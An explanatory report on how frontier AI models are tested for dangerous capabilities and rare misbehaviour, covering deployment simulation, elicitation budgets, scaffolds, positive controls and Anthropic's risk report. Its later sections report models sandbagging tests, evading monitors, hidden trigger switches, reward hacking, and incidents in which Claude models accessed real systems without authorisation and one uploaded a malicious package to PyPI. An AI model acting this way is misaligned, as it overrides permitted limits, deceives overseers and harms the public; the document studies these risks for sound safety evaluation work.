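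They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Where OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult prompts could also give a prediction, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the tests were right 54% of the time.

Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation is easier to achieve when some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model was at least as accurate overall as the simulation, by the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. However, the simulation gave the better forecast for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

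The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

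Outside researchers can try a weaker version by replaying public conversations. When Williams and colleagues did this with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's own recent data.

Replaying conversations is still limited by sample size. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. The main analysis also left out enterprise customers and software that connects directly to the model, so it would miss attacks through those routes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to targeted evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

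### Catastrophic cases that break the estimates

| Method | What testers need | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Both models' output probabilities and, to build the unsafe version, the original's weights | The unsafe version rarely takes an important route to harm |
| Copying promising partial answers | The model's activations | Harmful answers give no early sign, so the estimate is very noisy |
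| Extreme-value forecast | Elicitation probabilities for a sample of future prompts | The worst prompts don't follow the trend of the others |
| Splitting with black-box access | Responses and a graded measure of severity | Harm is all or nothing |
| Deployment simulation | Recent conversations and realistic copies of tools | The failure is very rare or arises from a new use |

All of these methods estimate how often a response meets the chosen test for harm, which is usually an AI judge's verdict. If the true rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 100,000, the estimate will be about 11 times the true rate. Importance sampling doesn't remove this error, because it reweights the false alarms along with the real cases. Random misses do less damage, since a judge that overlooks half of all harmful responses only halves the estimate. A judge that always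 misses the worst responses is more dangerous. It might recognise familiar instructions for making a weapon but not a new method that no human expert has described.

The forecast by Jones and colleagues describes the worst prompt that users would send if they kept drawing from the same source. They did not test it on attackers who adapt after each failure. Someone who finds a wording that works 19% of the time can reuse or share it, and the average rate over all prompts is then a poor measure of the risk.

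The forecast also assumes that the rest of the tail follows the trend in the ten highest scores. Suppose a model behaves dangerously only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Its elicitation probability could be close to one for prompts with the phrase and close to zero for all others. If none of the 900 test prompts contains the phrase, the line through the ten highest scores will not predict the dangerous behaviour. The forecast will also miss any behaviour that appears only outside tests.

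Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could sample riskier conversations more often and then correct for the oversampling, as importance sampling does. This would help with rare failures in familiar kinds of use, but not with failures that depend on a tool no earlier model had, because none of the old conversations would lead to them.

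## How much results depend on the way a model is tested

More trials reduce random error, but they don't correct faults in the test set-up. If the model in the network test has too little computing time or clumsy tools, its five-hundredth attempt will fail for the same reason as its first. Kaur points out that a model's rate of harmful responses can change even when the model stays the same, because the rate also depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat that testers have in mind and the way they sample.

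### Error that more runs cannot remove

Suppose testers try m set-ups and run the model n times in each. If they pick the set-ups at random from the reasonable ones and the runs are independent, the variance of the average score is:

variance = σₛ² / m + σᵣ² / (mn)

Here σₛ is the standard deviation between set-ups and σᵣ is the standard deviation between runs within one set-up. The typical error of the average is the square root of the variance. Extra runs in the same set-ups shrink only the second term. The table uses assumed standard deviations of 10 percentage points between set-ups and 30 between runs. The 30 is the standard deviation of pass-fail attempts with a 10% success rate.

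| Set-ups | Runs in each | Total runs | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10.4 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.0 points |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 7.7 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 4.4 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.2 points |

Doing ten times as many runs in a single set-up barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 100 runs over ten set-ups more than halves it. A confidence interval calculated only from 100 runs in one set-up would assume an error of 3 points and be less than a third as wide as it should be. Set-ups take a lot of work, because someone has to write and debug each one. If a new set-up takes as many resources as 100 runs, the most efficient plan with this much variation between and within set-ups is about 30 runs in each.

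Set-up error also tends to push scores below what the model can do, because a set-up can easily stop a model from using an ability it has but rarely gives it one it lacks. Averaging over many set-ups gives a precise estimate of how well the model does in a typical one, but this is the wrong measure when the concern is the best attacker, who will keep whatever works. If set-ups average 50 points and vary in a bell-shaped pattern with the same 10-point spread, the best of ten will score about 65 points on average and the best of 100 about 75.

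Testers could report their highest score instead, but that score is partly luck. With ten set-ups and ten runs in each, the highest observed score would average about 71 points, while the set-up that produced it would average about 61 over many runs. They can correct this by running that set-up again and reporting only the new runs. Even then, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do, since an attacker may find a better set-up that the testers didn't try.

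### Budgets far above the usual limits

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, measured how much of the elicitation gap comes from computing budgets, using up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. It tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. For the other two benchmarks, both in cybersecurity, it reused the institute's earlier results, which covered ten models on one and five on the other.

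The models had 5 to 30 million tokens per run on the five main benchmarks, and 50 or 100 million on the cybersecurity ones. When a run on the main benchmarks grew past 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and continued from the summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended early if it kept giving essentially the same one. In half of these runs the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only an acknowledgement of the submission. Each model made five runs per task under each condition.

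The table gives the average gain over the typical published limit. McFadyen and colleagues measured from the highest published limit where limits varied. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget that produced it.

| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
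| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the budget rose by only about a third. The models improved faster per tenfold increase in budget than they did on Humanity's Last Exam. The 7.3 million tokens also correspond to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, whereas the median task allows 15 minutes. HealthBench is the clearest case where extra computing did almost nothing, even though the budget was more than 600 times the usual one. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models.

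McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether the curves had levelled off by the end of the run, which they defined as rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in budget. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench, but all six had levelled off on HealthBench within the usual limit. The other three main benchmarks gave mixed results.

The cybersecurity benchmarks are the closest to a dangerous capability evaluation. One consists of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must exploit a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. None of the ten models' scores had levelled off at 50 million tokens. The other, The Last Ones, is a single simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability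 early, while Claude Mythos Preview stopped at a high score short of the maximum.

These methods are deliberately simple, and more elaborate ones might elicit more capability. However, the results may overstate what attackers could achieve if they can't recognise a correct submission themselves, because the researchers counted a run as successful if any submission was correct, even when the model couldn't identify which one. When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

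Feedback itself made a large difference on some tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing more than one submission added 25.2 points with feedback on each answer and 9.3 points without it. Testers therefore need to decide whether a real attacker could check the model's work and, if so, give the model feedback.

### Why the same budget understates newer models more

McFadyen and colleagues found that a fixed limit can understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones. The researchers analysed six benchmarks by counting only the tasks that a model solved in at least two runs. Newer models solved more tasks on all six. On the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the gains came mainly on the harder tasks. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on five of the six. Their use of tokens improved less evenly.

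Hard tasks tend to need long runs, so a low limit on run length cuts short many of the tasks on which newer models outperform older ones. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving up to larger budgets. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so that pattern could depend on a few of them.

Suppose a larger budget raises an old model's score from 10% to 12% and a new model's from 14% to 30% (these numbers are hypothetical). Testers who use the small budget will see a gain of four points between generations, and those who use the large one will see 18. This is a particular problem for developers who compare a new model with one already judged safe, because they may conclude from the small gain that they don't need to test further.

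Newer models usually gained less than older ones from dividing a fixed budget among several separate runs, apparently because they made better use of a single long run.

Testers with limited computing who want to bound a rare behaviour may be tempted to shorten each trial, because under the rule of three, more trials give a tighter bound. On FrontierMath, one long run did better than ten runs a tenth as long until the total budget reached about 9 million tokens, even though the ten counted as a success if any of them succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs did better once the total budget reached about 219,000 tokens. Testers who cut each network attack short to fit in more of them could get a tighter bound, but on a success rate much lower than an attacker would achieve.

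### Scaffolds and settings

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, returns their results and organises its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. The simplest was a loop in which the model alternated between thinking and acting. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. The third required the model to write a full plan before using any tools. Each of five models attempted every question up to three times with each scaffold.

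On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the simple loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. That 28-point gap excludes attempts interrupted by a software fault on Anthropic's side, and it halves if those attempts count as failures. The simple loop also had different tools, including a web browser in place of a search tool, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tools from that of how the scaffold organised the work. The distinction hardly matters for a threshold test, because both are part of elicitation. Starace also left the models' reasoning modes off throughout. A determined user would probably turn them on, and the gaps might then be different.

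Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This was true of Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. It was not true on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. On those questions, the scaffold with a planner, actor and rater clearly beat the simple loop for all three Anthropic models, but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5. Testers therefore can't assume that the best scaffold for one model will suit another. The simple loop made the most tool calls, averaging 22 per harder question compared with nine and six for the other two scaffolds, but it did not perform best.

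Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues that found a similar gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. Other work that Starace cites suggests that changing the scaffold shifts models' scores but leaves their ranking fairly stable. A stable ranking helps someone choosing the best model, but a pass-fail evaluation compares a model's score with a fixed threshold, so a shift in scores can change the result.

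Changing two settings can be enough to change a model's score substantially. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, and 100% on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz quotes these figures from ARC Prize, the benchmark's maker, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two test set-ups in its results for an earlier version of the model. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. At "low" reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the standard set-up and 98.0% on the adapted one. The adapted runs also cost less, so attempts to save money do not explain the low scores.

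OpenAI had found the same problem in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with two settings turned on. The standard software had been discarding the oldest part of the record and, after every move, the model's reasoning, so the model had to work the game out again each turn. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, so the standard score understated what ordinary customers could get from the model, not only what expert attackers could.

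ARC Prize now reports both results. It keeps the standard set-up because a shared, minimal interface allows fair comparisons between companies' models. That is sensible for a leaderboard, but someone assessing danger should give more weight to the higher score. The low score made OpenAI's model look bad, so OpenAI had a good reason to look for the fault. A developer has much less reason to look for faults in the test when its model gets a low score on a dangerous capability evaluation.

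Readers often can't tell which settings a test used. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 published sources of results on their five main benchmarks gave no token limit. *Frontier Lag* found that only 21.2% of the full texts of academic papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

### Checking the procedure on known models

Testers can't list every set-up they failed to think of, but they can measure how often their procedure misses a capability. They apply the whole procedure to a positive control, a model known to have the capability, with the same scaffold, budget, staff and stopping rules as in the real evaluation. The share of attempts in which they detect the capability is q₁. They also test models that lack the capability, and the share of attempts in which the procedure wrongly reports it is q₀. Ideally, the staff wouldn't know which kind of model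 they were testing, because people search harder when they know there is something to find.

Kaur calculates how much evidence each negative result then provides:

bits per negative trial = log₂ [(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]

A single negative campaign provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe if the detection rate is 0.9 and the false alarm rate is 0.1. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts, all without a harmful response, to provide the same amount if a dangerous model responded harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and a safe one to 0.05%. A negative result provides little evidence when the detection and false alarm rates are close, and none when they are equal. With a detection rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.85, five negative campaigns together provide 2.92 bits, less than the single campaign above.

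An adaptive campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the answers before it. If the first idea is a dead end, the next 30 prompts may all be based on it. The detection rate of 0.9 also applies to the whole campaign, so applying it to each of 100 prompts would give 317 bits instead of the correct 3.17. To get a second trial, testers must start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over.

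Even then, two teams that work from the same handbook may miss the same capabilities, in which case the second negative result will add much less than another 3.17 bits of information.

The two error rates don't matter equally. The next table shows how much evidence each result provides at different rates.

| Detection rate (q₁) | False alarm rate (q₀) | Bits from a negative | Bits from a positive |
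|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 3.31 | 6.49 |
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| 90% | 50% | 2.32 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.85 | 2.32 |

A negative result loses little value when the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 10%, but it loses almost three-quarters of its value when the detection rate falls from 90% to 50%. This helps testers because the false alarm rate is harder to measure than the detection rate. The safe models used to measure it should otherwise be as capable as the model under test, so a much weaker model is a poor choice. Kaur notes that testers who can't estimate the false alarm rate can use an upper bound on it, which gives a cautious figure for the strength of the evidence. For a negative result, a rough bound is often enough.

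Testers need many campaigns to estimate the detection rate precisely. If they detect the capability in ten campaigns out of ten, the true rate could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. With a false alarm rate of 10%, a negative result would then be guaranteed to provide only about 1.8 bits. To show that the detection rate is at least 90%, and so justify the 3.17 bits, they would need 29 detections in a row. The campaigns should also cover several controls, just as runs should cover several set-ups, because a procedure may be good at finding a capability in one model and bad at finding it in another.

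### Fine-tuning as a stronger form of elicitation

Prompts, tools and budgets leave the model itself unchanged. Fine-tuning alters its weights, so it can draw out abilities that no prompt reaches. Testers might train a copy of the model on records of successful attacks on practice networks, then test it on networks it has not seen. The training can make the model stop refusing and teach it how the tools work. It can also turn something the model does once in 100 attempts into a habit. (Whether it also defeats deliberate underperformance is a separate question.)

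Barnett and Thiergart's objection that people can't supply examples of skills no human has applies to training on examples. Where software can check the outcome, such as whether a server was wiped, testers can instead use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. But if no attempt succeeds, the model can't learn from this training unless testers also reward partial progress.

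If the fine-tuned copy succeeds, critics can say the training taught it the skill. Testers can check this by giving the same training to a model that lacks the capability. If that model also succeeds, the training teaches at least some of the skill, and the false alarm rate has gone up.

If fine-tuning raised the detection rate from 60% to 90% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 30% (invented figures), a negative result would provide 2.8 bits instead of 1.2, while a positive result would provide 1.6 instead of 3.6. Fine-tuning can therefore make failure more reassuring and success less informative, much as an easier test would. It would make sense for testers to report results from before and after fine-tuning, and to rely more on the original model's successes and the fine-tuned copy's failures.

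The danger from a skill that a model can be taught depends on who can train the model. If the developer publishes the weights, attackers can fine-tune the model, so the danger includes skills that take a few hundred examples to add. If the developer provides access only through an interface, attackers can use only the training the developer offers.

### When no control resembles the newest model

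The main objection to positive controls is that developers most need to test models unlike any that came before, while a control is usually an older model or one trained to have the capability. Kaur acknowledges that testers have to assume the control is a valid stand-in. The experiments above give reasons to doubt that assumption, since newer models showed abilities that appeared only with larger budgets, and the best scaffold for one company's models was not always the best for another's. A procedure that works on an older control may therefore miss more in a newer model.

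Readers can allow for doubt about whether the control is a good match for the new model. Suppose that a procedure detects the capability in 90% of campaigns on the control, but might detect it in only 50% of campaigns on the new model. Someone who considers the two rates equally likely for the new model should average the chances of a miss, 10% and 50%, to get 30%. With a false alarm rate of 10%, a negative campaign then provides about 1.6 bits, half as much as if the control were known to be a good match.

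Developers can also make a control from the new model. One team trains a copy until it can demonstrably do the dangerous task, and another team, which doesn't know about the training, tests the copy with the usual procedure. This control has the same general abilities and works with the same tools as the model under test. But a skill just trained into a model may be easier to bring out than one that developed without targeted training, so the measured detection rate will probably be too high.

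Developers can also check their tests against past releases. Once a model is public, users keep finding better ways to work with it, and some of these methods will reveal a capability that the original tests missed. GPT-4 Turbo's jump on buffer overflows is one example. If developers kept a record of these cases, they could estimate how often their procedures detect capabilities that nobody deliberately trained, and whether that rate is falling from one generation to the next. The record would grow slowly and omit any capability not yet found.

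An imperfect control is more informative when the test procedure fails on it than when the procedure succeeds. If a team can't find a capability that it knows an older model has, it has little reason to trust a negative result from the same procedure on a newer, less familiar model.

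## Whether tested behaviour can rule out hidden capability

A positive control shows how often testers find a capability that they know is there. It can't show how often they would find one in a model that behaves differently in tests or deliberately performs below its ability. Barnett and Thiergart used cases of weak elicitation to argue that tests don't establish an upper limit on capability. Two papers from 2026 prove a similar conclusion mathematically. The proofs establish what a model could do, so how much they should lower confidence in a negative result depends on how likely trained models are to behave that way.

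### Failures that are rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model with an internal switch. The model gives the same answers as a safe model unless some feature of the input turns the switch on, which makes the model misbehave. That feature is rare in the tests but common in use.

This mismatch can arise without deception. In one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car is tested on data with very little snow, but its buyer lives where it snows all the time. CSIS notes that short benchmarks may similarly miss language model behaviour that appears only over repeated interactions or when the model has tools and long-term goals.

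Let ε be the share of test prompts that turn the switch on, and δ the share of prompts in real use that do. As with any rare behaviour, the probability that m independent test prompts all miss the switch is:

(1 − ε)^m

The testers' records are then exactly what a safe model would have produced, so no analysis of them can tell the two models apart. Let L be how much more harmful the average response is with the switch on than off, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two models' average harm in use differs by at least δL. Srivastava proves that for at least one of them, any estimate of that harm will be wrong on average by at least:

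(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

Testers who see no sign of the hidden behaviour can do little better than guess a value halfway between those of the two models. This guess is wrong by half the gap, whichever model they have. When the tests are almost certain to miss the behaviour, that error is about twice Srivastava's bound, so the bound is cautious.

Suppose that 10% of prompts in real use turn the switch on and that the model then always does harm, so δL is 0.1.

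| Test prompts | Chance of seeing nothing if 1 test prompt in 1,000 is a trigger | Minimum average error | Chance of seeing nothing if 1 in a million is a trigger | Minimum average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 59% | 1.5 points | 99.9% | 2.5 points |
| 2,100 | 12% | 0.3 points | 99.8% | 2.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | almost zero | 99.0% | 2.5 points |

After 2,100 clean prompts, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.14% on the rate of harm. That bound covers only prompts like those in the test, and the true rate in use is 10%. The table also shows that more testing removes the limit if one test prompt in 1,000 is a trigger, but barely changes it if one in a million is.

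### When testers choose their own prompts

Good testers don't draw prompts at random. They notice an odd answer and follow it up. Srivastava's proof for such testers scatters the triggers at random through all possible inputs, so earlier answers give no hint about where to look. Each new prompt hits a trigger with probability ε whatever the strategy, m prompts hit one with probability at most mε, and the minimum error becomes:

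(εL / 4) × (1 − mε)

This bound shrinks with ε because randomly scattered triggers are as rare for users as for testers. If one input in a million is a trigger, testing 2,100 prompts leaves a minimum error of about one in four million, 100,000 times smaller than the 2.5 points in the table. Harm at that rate can still matter for a popular model, but it comes from rare events rather than from a wide gap between tests and use.

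To restore the gap against testers who adapt, Srivastava has to assume that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. If only someone with the key can construct the inputs that turn the switch on, testers have practically no chance of finding one, while every input in deployment could be one. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, although much of modern cryptography relies on them. The proof also fails if testers can compute the function in the easy direction.

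The more practical objection is that someone must hold the key and use it after release. This would be a deliberately planted backdoor, and there is little reason to expect ordinary training to produce one. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds apply to worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models contain such switches.

### How a strong examinee can imitate a weak one

Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that a model must treat two inputs the same way if it cannot tell them apart, and can still do so even if it can tell them apart. A model that draws every distinction its examiner draws can therefore give exactly the same replies as a weaker model that relies only on those distinctions. An examiner who sees only the replies cannot tell the two models apart.

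Mahran illustrates this with a judge who tests examinees on worked solutions. Each solution has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. The judge shows the examinee a solution and accepts any reply with the same final answer, without reading the reasoning. Only one of the first two examinees can spot flawed reasoning, but both reply with a valid solution that has the right final answer, so the judge can't tell them apart. A third examinee misreads every 8 as a 3. It must give the same reply to a solution ending in 8 as to the same solution ending in 3, so it fails on one of them.

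A detector that treated failure as a sign of concealment would flag the honest examinee that misreads digits and miss the one hiding its skill. A second judge who reads the reasoning gives the skilled examinee a way to show its ability, but if that examinee keeps replying as before, it still looks exactly like the one that can't spot flaws.

The proof assumes that the model's reply depends only on the current input, with no memory of earlier questions (any randomness counts as part of the input). It also assumes that the examinee knows how the weaker model would reply. The proof shows that suitable replies exist, but not that a real model could work them out, and copying a weaker model's mistakes consistently across thousands of questions takes skill. A clumsy imitation won't necessarily expose the model, however. Mahran notes that it may look like some other honest model, unless testers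 have a good idea of what mistakes honest models make.

A model must draw the distinctions that a task depends on, but drawing them is far from enough to do the task. A program that only copies its input draws every possible distinction between inputs and has no other skill. A language model can tell two gene sequences apart as text without knowing what either gene does.

Language models can copy their prompts, so they meet the theorem's condition for imitation almost automatically, whether or not they have a dangerous skill to hide. This limits what the theorem implies about danger. Mahran concludes that a safety case based only on behaviour must assume that the model is cooperating. This seems right, but developers can look for evidence for that assumption.

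### From possible to probable

Suppose a share s of dangerous models would hide the capability perfectly. The example test from earlier flags 80% of the dangerous models that don't hide it and 10% of safe models. A dangerous model then tests negative with probability s + 0.2 × (1 − s). The last column of the table shows a better test, which flags every dangerous model that doesn't hide the capability but still flags 10% of safe models. All the figures assume a 50% probability, before testing, that the model is dangerous.

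| Dangerous models that hide the capability | After a negative on the example test | After a negative on the better test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 0% |
| 1% | 19% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 24% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% | 36% |
| All | 53% | 53% |

If only 1% of dangerous models would hide the capability, concealment adds little to an ordinary test's other errors. If half would hide it, even the better test provides little reassurance, no matter how many times testers repeat it.

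The formal results show that testers can't prove from behaviour alone that s is zero, but they don't show that s is large. To contribute to s, a model must recognise the test, have some reason to do badly on it, and do so without leaving signs that anyone notices. All of these may become more likely as models improve, so an estimate of s from one generation may be too low for the next.

### Test recognition and underperformance in current models

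Researchers cannot easily measure how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it. A model's statements about its situation can also be misleading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

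In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. But the environment contained clear evidence that the model was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the real setting clearer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

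The model did not hold back, whatever it had recognised. Capability testers want a model to do its best when it thinks it is being tested. Such a belief is a much bigger problem for tests of propensity, because testers can't tell whether the model would behave the same way if it thought the consequences were real.

Mahran reviews several experiments on underperformance. Van der Weij and colleagues found that models could selectively do worse on questions about dangerous capabilities, and could learn to roughly match a weaker model's scores. Li and colleagues told models to underperform while another AI model monitored their written reasoning and answers. The monitor missed 2–6% of the attempts that lowered the score when the models didn't know they were being monitored, and 16–36% when they did. Most models were also less able to lower their scores when they tried to be covert.

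In those experiments, people instructed or trained the models to do badly. There is less evidence of models doing so on their own. Mahran cites 2024 tests in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus appeared to underperform to pursue a goal they had acquired in training. In a 2025 experiment, Mistral Large underperformed after finding a note that gave it an incentive to do so, even though it was told to do its best. These models are far weaker than today's, so the results are a poor guide to how often current models underperform on their own.

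Training can also produce something like Srivastava's switch. Qureshi, summarising Owain Evans's work, describes models that pass standard safety evaluations but still misbehave when a prompt contains a cue that the testers didn't know to try. This makes the worst-case model more plausible, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such behaviour.

### Evidence that does not depend on cooperation

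Mahran's theorem applies only to a model that stays the same, so testers can get around it by changing the model. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden skill. Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting was enough to recover hidden skills on multiple-choice questions, but in one model only fine-tuning recovered the ability to write code. In both studies the researchers created the concealment themselves. Concealment that developed over a long training run might be harder to remove, so failing to find a skill by fine-tuning is weaker evidence of its absence than these successes suggest.

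Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights, which normally makes a model worse. When models were told to underperform, some amount of noise significantly raised the score in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, apparently because it disrupted the underperformance before it destroyed the skill. In the Mistral Large experiment, two noisy versions scored 100% on 30 mathematics problems, compared with 66.6% without noise. The researchers cautioned that the effect may be weaker on harder benchmarks, and dangerous capability evaluations often use hard tasks.

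Testers can also look inside the model. A probe is a small program that reads a model's activations and tries to detect something specific, such as whether a switch is on. Srivastava calculates how many samples testers need to estimate average harm in use to within e, with a probability η of missing by more:

samples ≥ 18 / (γ² e²) × ln(12 / η)

Here γ is the share of triggers the probe detects, plus the share of other inputs it doesn't flag, minus one. If both shares are 90%, γ is 0.8, and testers need about 62,000 samples to be within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The formula doesn't include how rare triggers are in the test set.

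But the method requires samples from real use and a known error rate for the probe, which is hard to measure without examples of the trigger. If testers have real inputs and can score the harm in each response, they can average the scores instead, and a standard bound gives the same precision with about 740 samples. Most of the improvement therefore comes from having real inputs. Internal evidence is more useful when harm doesn't show in the output. Even then, Mahran points out, a probe can prove that a model draws a distinction, but it can prove that the model draws no distinction only if it preserves everything in the model's representation.

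Probes can still help as a source of evidence that the model doesn't control. Mahran proves that a model able to falsify one source can hide only what none of the other sources reveal, provided the examiner compares the sources and the model can't influence the others. A server log that the model can't edit meets the second condition much better than a written explanation, because the model writes both the explanation and the answer.

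Testers can also compare a model's performance on dangerous tasks with its performance on harmless tasks that need the same skills and that training rewards. Training usually rewards success at ordinary programming and network administration, so a model that consistently and deliberately did worse on them would receive less reward. If earlier models did about equally well on attack tasks and on administration tasks of similar difficulty, but a new model scores 10% on the first and 70% on the second, testers should suspect that something other than lack of skill is lowering the attack score. Refusals or the removal of dangerous material from the training data could also explain the gap. The comparison is less useful for skills with no close harmless equivalent, such as some steps in making a biological weapon.

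Monitoring a model in use addresses the mismatch directly. If 10% of real prompts activate Srivastava's switch, the chance that none of 30 monitored interactions will activate it is only 4%. Monitoring helps only if the misbehaviour is visible and someone checks the records, and it comes too late to prevent irreversible harm. If it catches half of all harmful events, on average one will go undetected before the first is caught.

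The Claude incidents show how slow detection can be. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

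### Anthropic's argument about covert capabilities

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) relies on several of these kinds of evidence. The first claim in its case on misalignment is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. If so, a seriously misaligned model would probably leave visible signs, so their absence is evidence against serious misalignment. The corresponding part of the February *Risk Report* (2026) began instead with expectations based on earlier models.

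The evidence that the models lack strong covert capabilities comes from tests in which they do poorly at complex reasoning without writing it down, leaving relevant things out of their written reasoning, and disguising their actions or misbehaving selectively. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) points out that a model with such capabilities might recognise these tests and do badly on purpose. He has doubts about the evidence but thinks the claim is probably true for now.

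The argument is less circular than it looks if these abilities develop gradually, because a model that is slightly good at hiding things should be caught before a later model becomes good enough to hide that skill as well. A sudden jump between generations would break this reasoning, and Anthropic lists sudden changes in capabilities and propensities with scale as one of four limitations. The other three are that models might already have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, that they may recognise evaluations more often than it thinks, and that some context-specific misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

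According to thezvi, Anthropic also concedes that many of its other claims would fail if the first one did. Together, the claims imply a very low risk, but the company rates the risk as low rather than very low to allow for uncertainty.

The incidents also show that misbehaviour can go unnoticed even when a model lacks the covert capabilities to hide it. The transcripts contained the models' reasoning and actions, but Anthropic still took months to notice.

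Outsiders have had limited means to check the argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

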